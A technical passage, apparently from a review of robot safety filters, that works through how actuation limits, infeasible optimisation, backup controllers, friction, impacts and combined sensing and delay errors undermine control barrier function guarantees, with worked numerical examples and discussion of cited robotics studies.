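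Position estimates can also go wrong for mechanical reasons. In March 2025, one of 540 drones in a display in Durham, England, climbed to 196 m and left its permitted area. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it landed in a hedge 50 m beyond the 60 m wide strip that the organisers had kept clear of people around the display. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the operator and the manufacturers concluded that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's satellite position and altitude. The AAIB also reports that a navigation fault took a test aircraft out of its permitted area over Salisbury Plain in December 2025, and that its operator then added software that can switch to other sources of navigation data.

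## Actuation limits

A safety filter protects the robot by changing its commands, which helps only if the motors and brakes can carry out the new ones. An actuator saturates when a command exceeds the force, speed or rate of change it can deliver. It then delivers its maximum, and the robot no longer moves as the model predicts. Unlike lag and delay, which affect every command, saturation affects only large ones, so a robot can work without trouble for months and saturate for the first time in an emergency.

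### Too fast to stop

Suppose the wall robot has perfect sensing and no lag or delay, but its brakes can slow it by at most 1.5 m/s². With α = 2 per second, the filter permits 2 m/s at one metre from the wall. The robot would then have to brake at 4 m/s² to stay within the filter's limit, so even at full braking it hits the wall at 1 m/s.

Braking at a constant rate a over a distance d takes 2ad off the square of the speed, and here 2² − 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 1. The robot can therefore stop in time only if

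v ≤ √(2ad)

At one metre, this gives a braking limit of 1.73 m/s, but the filter permits up to 2 m/s. Between those speeds, the robot satisfies the filter but no available action can prevent a collision with the wall. The mismatch grows with distance, because the filter's limit is proportional to distance while the braking limit grows only with its square root. At three metres, the filter permits 6 m/s, but the robot can stop in time only from 3 m/s or less. Within 75 cm of the wall, the filter's limit is stricter than the braking limit.

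The robot needs at least 2 m/s² of braking to stop by the wall, which is half of the full 4 m/s². With 3 m/s², it would exceed the permitted speed for a third of a second and then comply.

Lowering α also solves the problem, but it makes the robot slow down earlier than its brakes require. If the robot's top speed is 2 m/s, the filter first acts at a distance of 2/α and requires braking of 2α there, which the brakes can supply only if α is at most 0.75. At that value, the robot starts to slow down 2.67 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. At one metre it is limited to 0.75 m/s, less than half the speed the brakes allow.

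### Measuring the limits

A data sheet typically describes a motor at a fixed voltage and temperature, but the filter has to use limits that hold for the whole robot under unfavorable conditions.

| Limit | Why it gets worse in use | Test under load |
|---|---|---|
| Braking force or thrust | A payload adds mass | Command a full stop from top speed with the heaviest payload, and record the deceleration |
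| Speed | Slopes and payload | Drive up the steepest permitted slope, fully loaded |
| Rate of change | Motor current takes time to build up | Command a sudden change and record the steepest part of the response |
| Steering angle | The ground pushes back on the wheels | Drive full-lock circles at several speeds and measure their radius |
| Heat | Motor electronics cut the current when hot | Repeat the braking test after a long spell of hard work |
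| Battery voltage | Voltage drops with charge, and drops further under load | Repeat the braking test at the lowest permitted charge |

Heat and battery voltage matter mostly because they affect the available force and speed, so the decisive test combines a heavy payload, a hot motor and a low battery. Ground friction can also limit braking before the motors do. The filter should use the lowest measured deceleration. If it is set for 1.5 m/s² but the robot brakes at only 1.2 m/s², a robot travelling at 1.73 m/s one metre from the wall, which the filter allows, will hit the wall at 0.77 m/s.

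In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) fitted a curve from throttle to thrust using accelerometer and GPS data. The curve shifts with battery voltage. They say the altitude controller's integral term, which builds up a correction for as long as an error persists, is generally enough to remove this drift. That is convincing for a hovering drone, which has spare thrust. But the integral term cannot restore the maximum thrust that the drone loses as its battery drains, and an emergency stop may need that thrust.

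### When no available command is safe

If the input is acceleration, the barrier condition has to involve speed. A common way to achieve this is to apply the condition twice, first to h and then to the quantity dh/dt + αh. For the wall with α = 2 both times, the robot must brake at no less than

4v − 4d

with v in m/s and d in metres. At one metre this is 4 m/s² for a robot moving at 2 m/s and nothing for a robot moving at 1 m/s. If the brakes give at most 1.5 m/s², no command satisfies the condition once v exceeds d + 0.375, and the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. What the robot does next depends on how someone wrote the software:

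- The solver reports a failure, and the program does whatever its author chose for that case. It may repeat the last command, stop the robot or pass the planner's command through.
- The program ignores the limits in the optimisation and clips the result to what the actuators can deliver. At the wall this means full braking, the best action available. With several inputs, clipping each one separately can change the direction of the command as well as its size.
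- The designer adds a slack variable δ ≥ 0 to the condition, dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ, and penalises δ heavily. The optimisation then has a solution, which breaks the barrier condition by roughly as little as possible.

None of these keeps the guarantee, because the proof needs the barrier condition to hold at every moment. Clipping and slack don't affect the guarantee while they are unused. Slack is also harmless in a condition unrelated to safety. For example, the racing-car filter of Lopes and colleagues adds slack to the condition that returns the car to its reference path, so the filter can relax path-following while strictly enforcing the barrier conditions.

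The problem can have a solution at one step and none at the next. Suppose a robot is two metres from the wall and moving at 2.375 m/s. The condition requires braking at exactly 1.5 m/s², which the brakes can provide. A tenth of a second later, the robot has slowed to 2.225 m/s and is 1.77 m from the wall, but the condition now requires 1.82 m/s² and the problem has no solution. The robot can still stop in time, since full braking from the start stops it 12 cm short of the wall. But if the program responds to the failure by passing on a planner's command to go faster, the robot will crash. Engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility, which means that a solution at one step ensures a solution at the next.

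Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, simulated this failure. The drone's planned path cut through two of three round obstacles, and the filter had to steer the drone around them using the same two-step condition. With 0.75 m/s² of acceleration available along each axis, the filter always had a solution, and the drone stayed a millimetre outside the required clearance. With 0.5 m/s², the filter had no solution at 352 recorded steps, about 3.5 seconds of a 22-second flight.

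The fallback in those steps was the original path-following command, clipped to the limits, so the drone went back to following a path through the obstacles when avoidance was most urgent. It intruded 1.415 m into the required clearance, compared with 1.421 m with no filter. The clearance included the drone's radius and a safety margin, but the intrusion still put the drone's centre within 30 cm of the centre of an obstacle about a metre in radius. Rahmadiansah states that the fallback carries no guarantee. Accelerating away from the obstacle as hard as possible would have been a better fallback, though at 0.5 m/s² it might also have failed. The failed run also had the smallest tracking error of all the acceleration limits tested, because the drone detoured less.

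### A humanoid toolkit and a model car

In *SPARK*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit of safety filters for humanoid robots and demonstrate it on a real Unitree G1, which moved its arms away from a person's hands. Their filters command velocities, which, they write, "implicitly assumes the robot can track an arbitrary velocity command immediately". Motors have limited torque, so a large change in velocity takes time, and they acknowledge that this delay can affect safety. The wall robot had the same problem, but the G1 has it in 20 joints and directions of travel at once. They plan to support filters that command higher-order quantities, such as acceleration.

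Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that SPARK doesn't distinguish unavoidable collisions from those a better method would have avoided. In their simulated task with 50 moving obstacles, in which only the arms and waist moved, the control barrier function filter reached its goal without a collision in 48 per cent of trials. Another filter in the toolkit succeeded in 95 per cent. If both filters faced the same settings, as Sun and colleagues describe, the barrier filter failed in at least 47 per cent of trials where a successful motion existed. Some of those failures may have been timeouts rather than collisions. Sun and colleagues attribute such failures to conflicting safety constraints, which can leave a filter without a solution even when each constraint is easy to satisfy alone.

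The model car of Lopes and colleagues sometimes hit the track boundary, which they attributed partly to the car's steering limits. Their reduced model is the unicycle, which can turn on the spot. A car with its wheels fully turned follows a circle of fixed radius, so its maximum turning rate falls with its speed and is zero at a standstill. If the radius is 30 cm, the car can turn at up to 3.3 radians per second when moving at 1 m/s, but only 0.67 radians per second at 0.2 m/s. A filter that slows the car and turns it sharply may therefore command a combination of speed and turning rate that the car can't achieve, even when each is within its own limit.

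This error is easy to fix. The turning rate may not exceed the speed divided by the radius, and because this condition is linear, it can be added directly to the quadratic program. The program may then be infeasible more often, but the filter will no longer depend on a turn that the car can't make. In another test, the car stopped when boundary constraints became active at the same time.

### Putting the brakes into h

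The cleanest remedy is to choose h so that a suitable command always exists. For a robot moving towards the wall, take

h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would remain after a full stop. If the robot brakes at a rate b, then dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a). Full braking makes this zero, which satisfies the barrier condition wherever h ≥ 0. The filter therefore has a solution in every state of the safe set, for any positive α.

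If actuation limits make it impossible to keep a robot within its chosen safe set, part of that set may still be usable. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) aims to find a smaller "inner safe set" and a controller that keeps the robot inside it while respecting the actuation limits. For the wall robot with the old speed limit of 2d, the largest such set keeps that speed limit within 37.5 cm of the wall and lowers it to √(3d − 0.5625) farther away, which is 1.56 m/s at one metre. The robot brakes steadily at 1.5 m/s² and then eases off over the last 37.5 cm.

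In *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) write each actuation limit as its own barrier function, as Kiss and colleagues did for a delayed car. They then use a smooth approximation of the minimum to combine the limits and the safety constraints into a single function, so one filter can enforce them all.

For robots without a convenient formula, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability accounts for actuation limits from the start. In the wall example, it would recover v ≤ √(2ad) exactly. Molnar and Ames note in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) that such methods can also handle disturbances at the same time, but that even a reduced model may have too many variables for them.

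### The backup set method

A designer may be unable to describe every state from which a robot can be saved, but still know one reliable way of saving it. The backup set method starts from a backup controller, such as full braking, and a backup set, such as standing still clear of obstacles. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, give three requirements for the pair:

- The backup set lies inside the constraint set.
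- The backup controller never commands more than the actuators can give.
- Once the robot is in the backup set, the backup controller keeps it there for all time.

The filter counts the current state as safe if the path simulated for the next T seconds under the backup controller stays in the constraint set and ends in the backup set. The filter of van Wijk and colleagues uses the same test but adds a tube for estimation error. At every update, the filter described here imposes barrier conditions at points all along the simulated path. With suitably chosen settings, the backup controller's own command always satisfies these conditions, so the optimisation always has a solution. The robot may never carry out the backup manoeuvre.

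For the wall robot, the backup controller brakes at 1.5 m/s². Starting one metre from the wall at 1.6 m/s, the simulated robot stops after 85 cm, so the state is safe. At 2 m/s it hits the wall, so the method excludes that state. The horizon T also limits speed, because the simulated robot has to stop within it. With T = 1 s, the robot may never exceed 1.5 m/s, even far from any obstacle.

Gacsi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of forward simulation with a one-variable example, dx/dt = x³ + u, where x has to stay between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.75. Above x = 0.79, x³ exceeds 0.5, so no allowed input can stop x from growing past 1. Their backup set covers only the range from −0.22 to 0.22. A filter that confined x to this range would be safe but very restrictive. Simulating four seconds ahead lets the filter allow a larger range.

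Gacsi and colleagues also point out that most earlier designers chose the backup set by physical intuition and did not necessarily check that the backup controller keeps the robot inside it. They instead construct a backup set so small that the backup controller never saturates there, which lets them prove that the robot stays inside using standard tools for linear systems. Their main application, a simulated car whose left and right wheels have different grip, belongs under the topic of friction.

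The other weakness is that a computer can impose the conditions at only a finite number of points along the path, so the robot might break the constraint between them. Molnar and Ames used 80 intervals over four seconds for a robot moving at up to 0.2 m/s, so the robot travels at most a centimetre between points. With the same time intervals, a drone at 30 m/s would travel 1.5 m between points, far enough for its path to cross a pole.

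### Conditions on the full robot

The guarantee so far covers only the model in the forward simulation. Molnar and Ames run that simulation on a reduced model, the unicycle, and ask what the full robot must do for the guarantee to carry over. The unicycle's speed is between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, and its turning rate is at most 0.3 radians per second. Because of the minimum speed, the robot can't stay safe by stopping. Instead, the backup controller turns it away from the obstacle as fast as possible and drives it off at top speed.

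As in the work of Lee and colleagues, the discrepancy compares the robot's motion with the commanded motion, so it includes tracking error. In the ideal case it dies away, staying below A·e^(−λt). The guarantee then carries over if α < λ and the barrier value at every point of the simulated path is at least

D·A·e^(−λt)/(λ − α)

where D limits how strongly that value depends on the current state. (A matching condition applies to the backup set.) With A = 0.5 m/s, λ = 4, α = 2 and D = 1, the robot needs 25 cm to spare at the start, and the requirement fades as its tracking improves.

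Real discrepancies don't decay to zero, so Molnar and Ames also give a robust variant that allows the squared discrepancy to settle at a level B. The filter adds a term σ‖∇h‖² to each barrier condition, with the gradient taken through the simulated path, so a larger σ makes this variant more cautious. The full robot then stays in a slightly enlarged set, where the barrier values are at least −B/(4σα). With their settings of σ = 0.1 m/s and α = 1, a lasting discrepancy of 0.1 m/s enlarges the set by 2.5 cm.

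However, the stricter conditions may rule out every available command, including the backup controller's. Molnar and Ames therefore add slack variables with a very large penalty, and leave it to future research to find a robust filter that provably always has a solution. For now, the designer has to choose between the standard filter, which always has a solution but assumes that the discrepancy vanishes, and the robust filter, which tolerates a lasting discrepancy but may have no solution.

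In simulation, the robust version steered a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot whose full model has 36 state variables, around an obstacle. The standard version came closer to breaking the safety condition. The speed and turning commands stayed within bounds, but the robot's actual speed could exceed them, and the bounds did not apply to the torques in its legs. Torque limits enter the theorem only through the assumption about tracking, so a robot whose motors saturate in a sharp turn may not achieve the value of λ on which the guarantee depends.

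### Racing drones at a virtual fence

The strongest hardware evidence comes from Singletary and colleagues, who put a backup filter on a racing drone with a human pilot. The filter had to keep the drone inside a virtual box, with a backup controller that brought it to a near stop and moved it away from the fence if it was too close. They simplified the method so that it needs no optimisation. The filter sends a weighted average of two commands:

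w × (pilot's command) + (1 − w) × (backup command)

The weight w is close to 1 when the simulated stop ends well inside the box, and it falls to zero as the lowest barrier value along that stop approaches zero. When w is zero, the backup controller has full control, and by construction it keeps the drone inside the box. If both commands respect the actuation limits, their weighted average does too.

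In one test, the pilot flew the drone at the fence at 104 km/h and tried to push through it. The drone began to brake 15 m away, tilted almost 90 degrees and stopped 1.7 m short. Stopping in that distance required an average deceleration of about 31 m/s², more than three times gravity, which few other robots could manage. In the other main test, the pilot sent no commands once the drone was at 70 m, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell until it reached 60 km/h, then recovered and stopped 1.8 m above the ground. There were no violations in four further flights, each with two to four approaches to the fence.

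The simulated fall reached 70 km/h because the model left out air resistance. This error is on the safe side, since drag helps a drone stop. The tests are good evidence for a drone whose thrust has just been measured, but they include no flights with a deliberately drained battery or an added payload, the conditions most likely to make the simulation overestimate the drone's ability to stop. *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) also reports hardware tests of collision avoidance with several racing drones.

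### Computing time and caution

The simplification was needed to reduce computing time. To impose barrier conditions along the simulated path, the full method must also calculate how each point on the path would shift if the current state changed. For a model with n state variables, it must solve n + n² differential equations at every update. Singletary and colleagues say that the full optimisation typically needs a desktop-grade processor to run in real time. Their weighted average took about 0.35 ms to compute on a small microcontroller and was updated 400 times a second.

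van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, propose a compromise. They keep the weighted average but calculate the smallest share of the backup command that satisfies the barrier conditions, for which they have an explicit formula. This takes 3n equations. For their eight-variable aircraft model that is 24 instead of 72, and for a thirteen-variable quadrotor it would be 39 instead of 182. The price is that every input moves towards the backup command in the same proportion, so the filter can't correct an aircraft's roll and leave its climb alone.

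The two groups got conflicting results on which filter behaves better near the boundary. In a simulated pendulum, Singletary and colleagues found that the optimisation-based filter oscillated at aggressive settings but the weighted average didn't. In the simulations of van Wijk and colleagues, a weighted average with a hand-chosen weight made the aircraft roll from side to side along its fence, while the optimisation-based filter kept the flight smooth. The settings probably explain both results. Singletary and colleagues had adjusted their weight for the speed of approach, and their backup controller commanded motion away from the fence. They concede that their filter restricts motion along a boundary, which matters little at a fence but would matter in a race among obstacles.

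The backup manoeuvre also limits which states the method permits. A drone whose backup is to stop and hover can't use a gap that it could clear only by flying straight on. A longer horizon permits more states, but Gacsi and colleagues warn that it takes more computing time and makes the result more sensitive to model errors. They recommend a large backup set and a short horizon. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses the same problem by using one controller to enlarge the safe set and another to hold the robot in the backup set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) uses stored states to enlarge the safe set during operation, and demonstrates this with a simulated drone descending through a narrow slot.

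## Contact, slipping and impact

A wheeled robot needs friction with the floor to stop, however strong its brakes are. On a wet floor, strong brakes may be no better than weak ones, and the available friction can change from one metre to the next. Contact also causes large, sudden changes in motion. A foot loses its speed almost instantly when it lands, and a foot that slips no longer follows the equations that described it a moment earlier. The barrier proof does not account for the impact or the slip.

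### Braking on a slippery floor

The friction coefficient μ is the largest sideways force a contact can carry, divided by the force pressing the two surfaces together. On level ground the pressing force is the robot's weight, so the robot can brake at no more than μg, where g is 9.8 m/s². *SlipSense* (2026), a study of slip detection in legged robots, gives a coefficient of about 0.8 for a laboratory floor and about 0.1 for a vinyl sheet sprayed with lubricant.

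Suppose again that the wall robot's motors can brake at 1.5 m/s². At μ = 0.8 the floor would allow almost 8 m/s², so the motors set the limit and the robot stops from 1 m/s in 0.33 m. At μ = 0.1 the floor allows only 0.98 m/s², and stopping takes 0.51 m. The filter that includes the braking distance in h, with a = 1.5 m/s², still permits 1.73 m/s one metre from the wall. On the lubricated sheet, a robot starting at that speed from there hits the wall at 1.02 m/s even if it brakes as hard as the floor allows.

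Setting a to 0.98 m/s² lowers the limit at one metre to 1.40 m/s and restores the guarantee, provided that the whole floor has enough grip for that deceleration. The guarantee also requires the wheels to keep rolling. If they lock, the robot slides, usually with less friction than before, and its wheel encoders read zero while it is still moving. A filter that gets its speed from the encoders then treats the robot as stationary. If grip is uneven, as in the car simulations of Gacsi and colleagues, hard braking also turns the vehicle.

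### Friction cones and contact wrench cones

A friction cone is the set of forces that a contact point can carry without slipping. The force must point within an angle of arctan μ from the perpendicular to the surface, where μ is the coefficient of friction. This angle is 39 degrees for the laboratory floor and under 6 degrees for the lubricated sheet.

A foot or the base of a cabinet can also tip or twist. A wrench is a force together with a turning moment, and the contact wrench cone contains every wrench that a contact can carry without lifting off, sliding, tipping or twisting. *Trading Transparency for Stability* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives the measurements of a free-standing 12 kg cabinet whose handle is 80 cm up and whose front edge is 28 cm from its centre of mass. On wood, with a friction coefficient of 0.47, a horizontal pull of 41 N tips the cabinet before the pull reaches the 55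 N needed to slide it, so a check for sliding alone would miss the tipping. On laminate, with a coefficient of 0.28, it slides first, at 33 N.

In Zhou and Li's experiments, an operator used a robot arm with force feedback to open cabinet doors. If the operator asked for a pull outside the permitted set, the program substituted the nearest one inside it. A separate mechanism pushed back on the operator's hand near the limit. The program calculated the permitted set from the lowest plausible mass and friction, kept 70 per cent of the resulting limits and subtracted 2 N for noise and other small errors. Zhou and Li prove that a cabinet at rest stays at rest under any pull in this set, if the errors stay within their bounds and the motion is slow.

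With both mechanisms, the 12 kg cabinet never moved more than 5 mm in 25 trials, and it moved 0.9 mm on average. Under plain position control, it moved more than 5 mm in 8 of 25 trials, and the reported average was 9.4 mm. That average doesn't fit the count, because with only 8 trials above 5 mm it would require much more variation between trials than Zhou and Li report.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. With both mechanisms on, the peak pull averaged 80 per cent of the limit, and Zhou and Li say the program's correction stayed inactive. The push on the operator's hand, which the theorem doesn't cover, was probably the main thing keeping the pull below the limit. The theorem also excludes the jolt when the latch gives way. The theorem's friction allowance was 0.05, and Zhou and Li warn that an error of about 0.15, their figure for a dusty surface, uses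 up most of the margin. On the laminate, that error would leave a friction coefficient of only 0.13 to plan with.

### Balancing on one leg

For TOCABI, the humanoid from the collision experiments, Lee and colleagues compute the joint torques and foot forces together so that the planned forces stay within a contact wrench cone at each foot. In their balance test, the robot shifted its weight over its left foot, moved both hands and raised its right foot by 15 cm. It stayed up, and the point where the floor's force acted on it stayed under the left sole, which measures 15 by 30 cm. The robot fell when they used only joint feedback, which pulls each joint towards its planned position.

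The fall shows that joint feedback alone is inadequate, but not how much the contact constraints contribute, because the comparison also removed the computed torques that support the robot's weight and steer the forces at its feet. Measuring the constraints' contribution would require computing the torques in the same way but without the constraints. Lee and colleagues also say that the robot may still lose its balance if the ground's height or friction is uncertain.

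Measuring friction beforehand does not remove this uncertainty. *Walking on Roofs* (2026), which tested a four-legged robot on roof surfaces, found that friction measurements alone could not predict how well it would walk. Individual terrain features were the main cause of the slips. They can raise the sideways force on a foot until the total force falls outside the friction cone, even where the friction coefficient is high.

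### Why an impact is not a small disturbance

In a collision the robot's position changes smoothly, but its speed jumps, and so does any h that depends on speed. Suppose the wall robot is one metre away, moving at 1 m/s on a dry floor where it can brake at 1.5 m/s², so that h = d − v²/(2a) is 0.67 m. A trolley bumps it from behind and its speed jumps to 2 m/s. This reduces h to −0.33 m, and the robot can't stop in time, although the filter met the theorem's conditions. If the bump lasted a millisecond, it accelerated the robot at 1,000 m/s². A designer could include that figure in a disturbance bound, but the brakes could never compensate for it.

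Expected impacts also cause tracking errors, because they never happen exactly on time. Suppose a plan has a foot landing at 1 m/s and stopping immediately, but the foot lands 10 ms late. Its speed is wrong by 1 m/s for those 10 ms. If it lands 1 ms late, the error is still 1 m/s but lasts only 1 ms. *Sensitivity analysis of hybrid systems with state jumps* (2014) describes this as a problem with the obvious definition of tracking error, which is the difference between the planned and actual states.

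van Steen, van de Wouw and Saccon (2024), in *Impact-Aware Control using Time-Invariant Reference Spreading*, explain what an ordinary controller does with such an error. It responds with a burst of motor effort, which can cause vibration or damage the hardware. When two arms grab a box, one touches it slightly before the other, and velocity feedback becomes unreliable until both have a firm hold. Their controller has one planned motion for before the impact and another for after it, with a separate mode in between that follows position instead of velocity. They tested it in 600 experiments on real arms. An earlier study they cite predicted the jump in velocity with an average error of 3.55 per cent, so the size of an impact may be easier to predict than its timing.

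A controller can do little during an impact, so it has to act beforehand. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues note in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) that stopping a robot arm once it detects contact with a person is too slow to reduce the first peak in force much. Their method calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be in the next moments. If the two could touch, it slows the arm until its kinetic energy is below the injury limit for the part of the body it could hit.

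The limit also depends on whether the arm could trap the person or only push them away. The safe force can be up to 20 times higher if the person is free to move, so a filter that treats every contact as clamping makes the arm needlessly slow. *Compliant Explicit Reference Governor for Contact Friendly Robotic Manipulators* (Gautam, Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) likewise limits the arm's total energy at contact. Both safety conditions allow contact but not a dangerous amount of energy.

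### Models with modes and jumps

Hybrid dynamics combine continuous motion with instantaneous changes. A hybrid model has several modes, such as "foot in the air" and "foot on the ground", each with its own equations. A guard is the condition for switching between modes, such as the foot's height reaching zero. A reset maps the state just before the switch to the state just after it. For a ball that keeps 80 per cent of its speed when it bounces, the reset reverses the velocity and multiplies it by 0.8.

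A safety proof for such a model has to check the motion within each mode and every jump. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) sets separate conditions for motion and jumps. In the wall example, a designer could model the trolley's bump as a reset that adds up to 0.5 m/s to the robot's speed. The robot then has to stay at least 0.5 m/s below its braking limit, which means at most 1.23 m/s when it is one metre away on a dry floor. This margin protects it from one bump, but if that bump takes it right to the braking limit, any further bump before it stops will send it into the wall.

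*Walk the PLANC* (2026), on humanoids walking across small footholds, uses a reset that assumes each landing is instantaneous and the foot neither rebounds nor slips. If the foot does slip, the model needs another mode, with equations for sliding.

Another approach avoids derivatives and compares the robot's state at separate moments. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) compares states from one footfall to the next. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, compare them at fixed time steps. Their filter requires the barrier value at the next step to stay high enough under the worst permitted disturbance, so it doesn't matter whether the velocity jumped between steps.

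With this filter, a real four-legged Unitree Go2 jumped across a 25 cm gap, although the controller that the filter supervised could only walk in the right direction. The filter made the robot build up speed, crouch and jump, and the robot landed safely on the far side and stayed safe. In simulation, a filter that only avoided failures left the robot's hind legs on the starting side. Another that required the robot to reach the far side, but not to remain safe there, made it jump and land badly. The theorem applies to exact barrier values, but the robot used approximations learned by trial and error, so the jump is a good demonstration of the method but is not covered by the formal guarantee.

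In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) extend the reachability method to models with several modes. Their calculation covers switches chosen by the controller, switches triggered by the state, resets and bounded disturbances. The filter can override both the controller's choice of mode and its continuous command, and they prove that it keeps the modelled robot in the safe set under any controller. They tested the framework on a real four-legged robot, but the theorem depends on the model having the right modes, guards and resets.

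### Two arms hitting a board

Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, fit a two-mode hybrid model to recordings of a real robot arm striking a surface. Without contact, the arm behaves like a mass on a spring with a damper, and during contact the surface pushes back like a second spring and damper. The model switches modes at one height as the arm descends and at another as it rises.

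They add uncertainty to the motion in each mode, to the measurements and to the state at each switch. In their general definition, the model may also switch at any point within a guard region, not only at an exact height. An optimisation program then searches for the mass, stiffness, damping and switching heights that need the least added uncertainty to explain every recording. It splits each recording at the switches to fit the two modes separately.

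The test arms had three joints each and reaches of 76 cm and 104 cm. They struck a wooden board at speeds between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s, five times at each speed.

| Recordings used to build the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten from the shorter arm, at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | covered all its recordings at the three speeds in between, but not those at 0.25 m/s |
| The same ten, plus one at 0.25 m/s | covered its recordings at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s |
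| The same ten, plus one from the longer arm at 0.2 m/s | covered both arms at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, except for an error of under 0.2 mm lasting 0.05 s |

The model failed at 0.25 m/s because the force of the collision tilted the arm's mounting, which hardly happened at lower speeds. Adding one recording fixed this but widened the model's allowance for error in the measured force from about 154 N to 240 N in either direction. The force limit in the paper's example is 300 N, so the wider model covers the recordings but would be of little use for proving that the force stays below the limit. Without the test at 0.25 m/s, nothing in the first ten recordings would have revealed the tilt.

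### When a disturbance bound is enough

A bounded disturbance can represent a contact effect if the equations still describe the robot and the bound is small enough for the controller to cope with. If either condition fails, the effect usually needs its own mode or reset.

| Contact effect | Is a bounded disturbance enough? |
|---|---|
| Less friction than expected, but the wheels still grip | Yes, with the braking limit for the most slippery permitted floor |
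| A slightly soft floor under a foot that stays in contact | Usually, if tests give a limit on the resulting error |
| An impact a few milliseconds early or late | For position, often; for speed, no |
| A wheel or foot that starts to slide | Only if the robot can do without the lost force; otherwise it needs a sliding mode |
| A foot that finds no ground | No, because the supporting force is missing; it needs a mode without contact |
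| A blow that changes the robot's speed | No, it needs a reset with a limit on the jump |

The third row depends on whether h includes speed. If a late impact makes the robot 1 m/s too fast for 10 ms, its position is wrong by only 1 cm. The formula D/α, which assumes the 1 m/s error lasts, gives an allowance of 50 cm at α = 2. This is valid but fifty times larger than needed when h depends only on position. If h also depends on speed, the allowance cannot be reduced this way.

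Planning for a range of contact times can help even without a formal guarantee. In *SURE* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues plan a separate continuation for each of several possible moments of impact and make them all rejoin a common path. They tested this on a robot arm catching a falling egg. The arm had no reliable contact sensor, so it followed only the middle continuation, but planning for the others had already changed how it approached the egg. With a catch after a bounce counted as half, this plan scored 85 per cent over 20 drops, compared with 45 per cent for a plan with one fixed contact time. Starting the arm 7 ms away from its best timing lowered either plan's score by 20 percentage points.

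Allowing for disturbances also seems to reduce violations on slippery floors, but not eliminate them. *SafeMind* (2026) reports 20 trials with four-legged robots on polished epoxy, where friction varied unpredictably. The violation rate was 11.2 per cent with an ordinary predictive controller and 3.0 per cent with a robust version.

Adding modes covers only the contacts the designer has thought of. Zhou and Li's friction model did not predict that a closed cabinet door would jam in its frame and drag the whole cabinet at about 30 N. They found this by slowly pulling on a closed door, and then added a separate limit of 26 N.

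## Adding the errors into one safety margin

A robot can pass a separate test for each kind of error and still hit the wall when the errors occur together. Take the wall robot with α = 1 per second, a lag τ of 0.25 s and a delay T of 0.25 s. The lag alone does no harm, because ατ is exactly 1/4. The delay alone does no harm either, because αT is 0.25 and the limit is 0.37. With both, a steady approach of the form e^(−rt) requires

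α = (r − τr²)·e^(−rT)

and the right-hand side never exceeds 0.64 for these values. At α = 1 the robot therefore goes past the wall.

### One stopping distance

The separate bounds also come in different units: seconds for delay and lag, m/s² for braking, centimetres for the sensor. The simplest way to combine them is to convert each into the distance it uses up before the robot stands still:

stopping distance = v(T + τ) + v²/(2a) + e

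Here v is the speed, a is the lowest braking rate measured under load, and e is the most by which the sensor can overestimate the distance. T has to include the time between updates. The robot can stop in time if the total is no more than the distance d that the sensor reads, which gives

v ≤ √(a²(T + τ)² + 2a(d − e)) − a(T + τ)

With T = τ = 0.25 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and e = 5 cm, the speed limit at one metre is 1.10 m/s, while the reduced model allowed 2 m/s. At 1.10 m/s, the delay and the lag each use up 27 cm of that metre, braking uses 40 cm and the sensor error 5 cm.

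| Permitted speed (m/s) | at 20 cm | at 1 m | at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced model alone, α = 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| All four errors | 0.26 | 1.10 | 2.32 |
| Half the delay, or half the lag | 0.31 | 1.22 | 2.47 |
| Twice the braking | 0.27 | 1.32 | 2.97 |
| Half the sensor error | 0.29 | 1.12 | 2.33 |

Better brakes raise the speed limit most at distances of one metre or more. At 20 cm, shortening the delay or lag helps most and better brakes help least. Even a perfect sensor would raise the limit at one metre only to 1.14 m/s, so improving the laser scanner is probably not the best first step for a team that wants a faster robot at that distance.

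The limit protects a robot that commands a full stop as soon as a reading puts it over the limit. A filter that instead slows the robot gradually, following the limit down as the wall gets closer, acts on old distances. The robot is therefore always moving a little too fast for its true distance, and the summed margin is no longer large enough.

### Errors that affect each other

Adding the errors can be too cautious, because the formula treats the lag as if the robot did nothing for τ seconds. In the lag model used so far, a stop command from 1.10 m/s calls for more braking than the robot can produce, so the brakes work at their limit from the start and the lag matters only near the end of the stop. The lag then adds aτ²/2 to the stopping distance, which is less than 5 cm instead of 27 cm, and the true speed limit at one metre is 1.31 m/s. If the braking force builds up gradually, the lag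 adds nearly the full 27 cm and the limit is 1.13 m/s. An engineer who doesn't know which model fits the robot has to use the formula's limit of 1.10 m/s.

Adding the errors can also give too small a margin, because the formula assumes that the robot isn't speeding up when the sensor takes its reading. If earlier commands are still accelerating it at 1.5 m/s² during the delay, a robot moving at 1.10 m/s reaches 1.47 m/s before the stop command takes effect. It then needs 1.46 m instead of 1 m.

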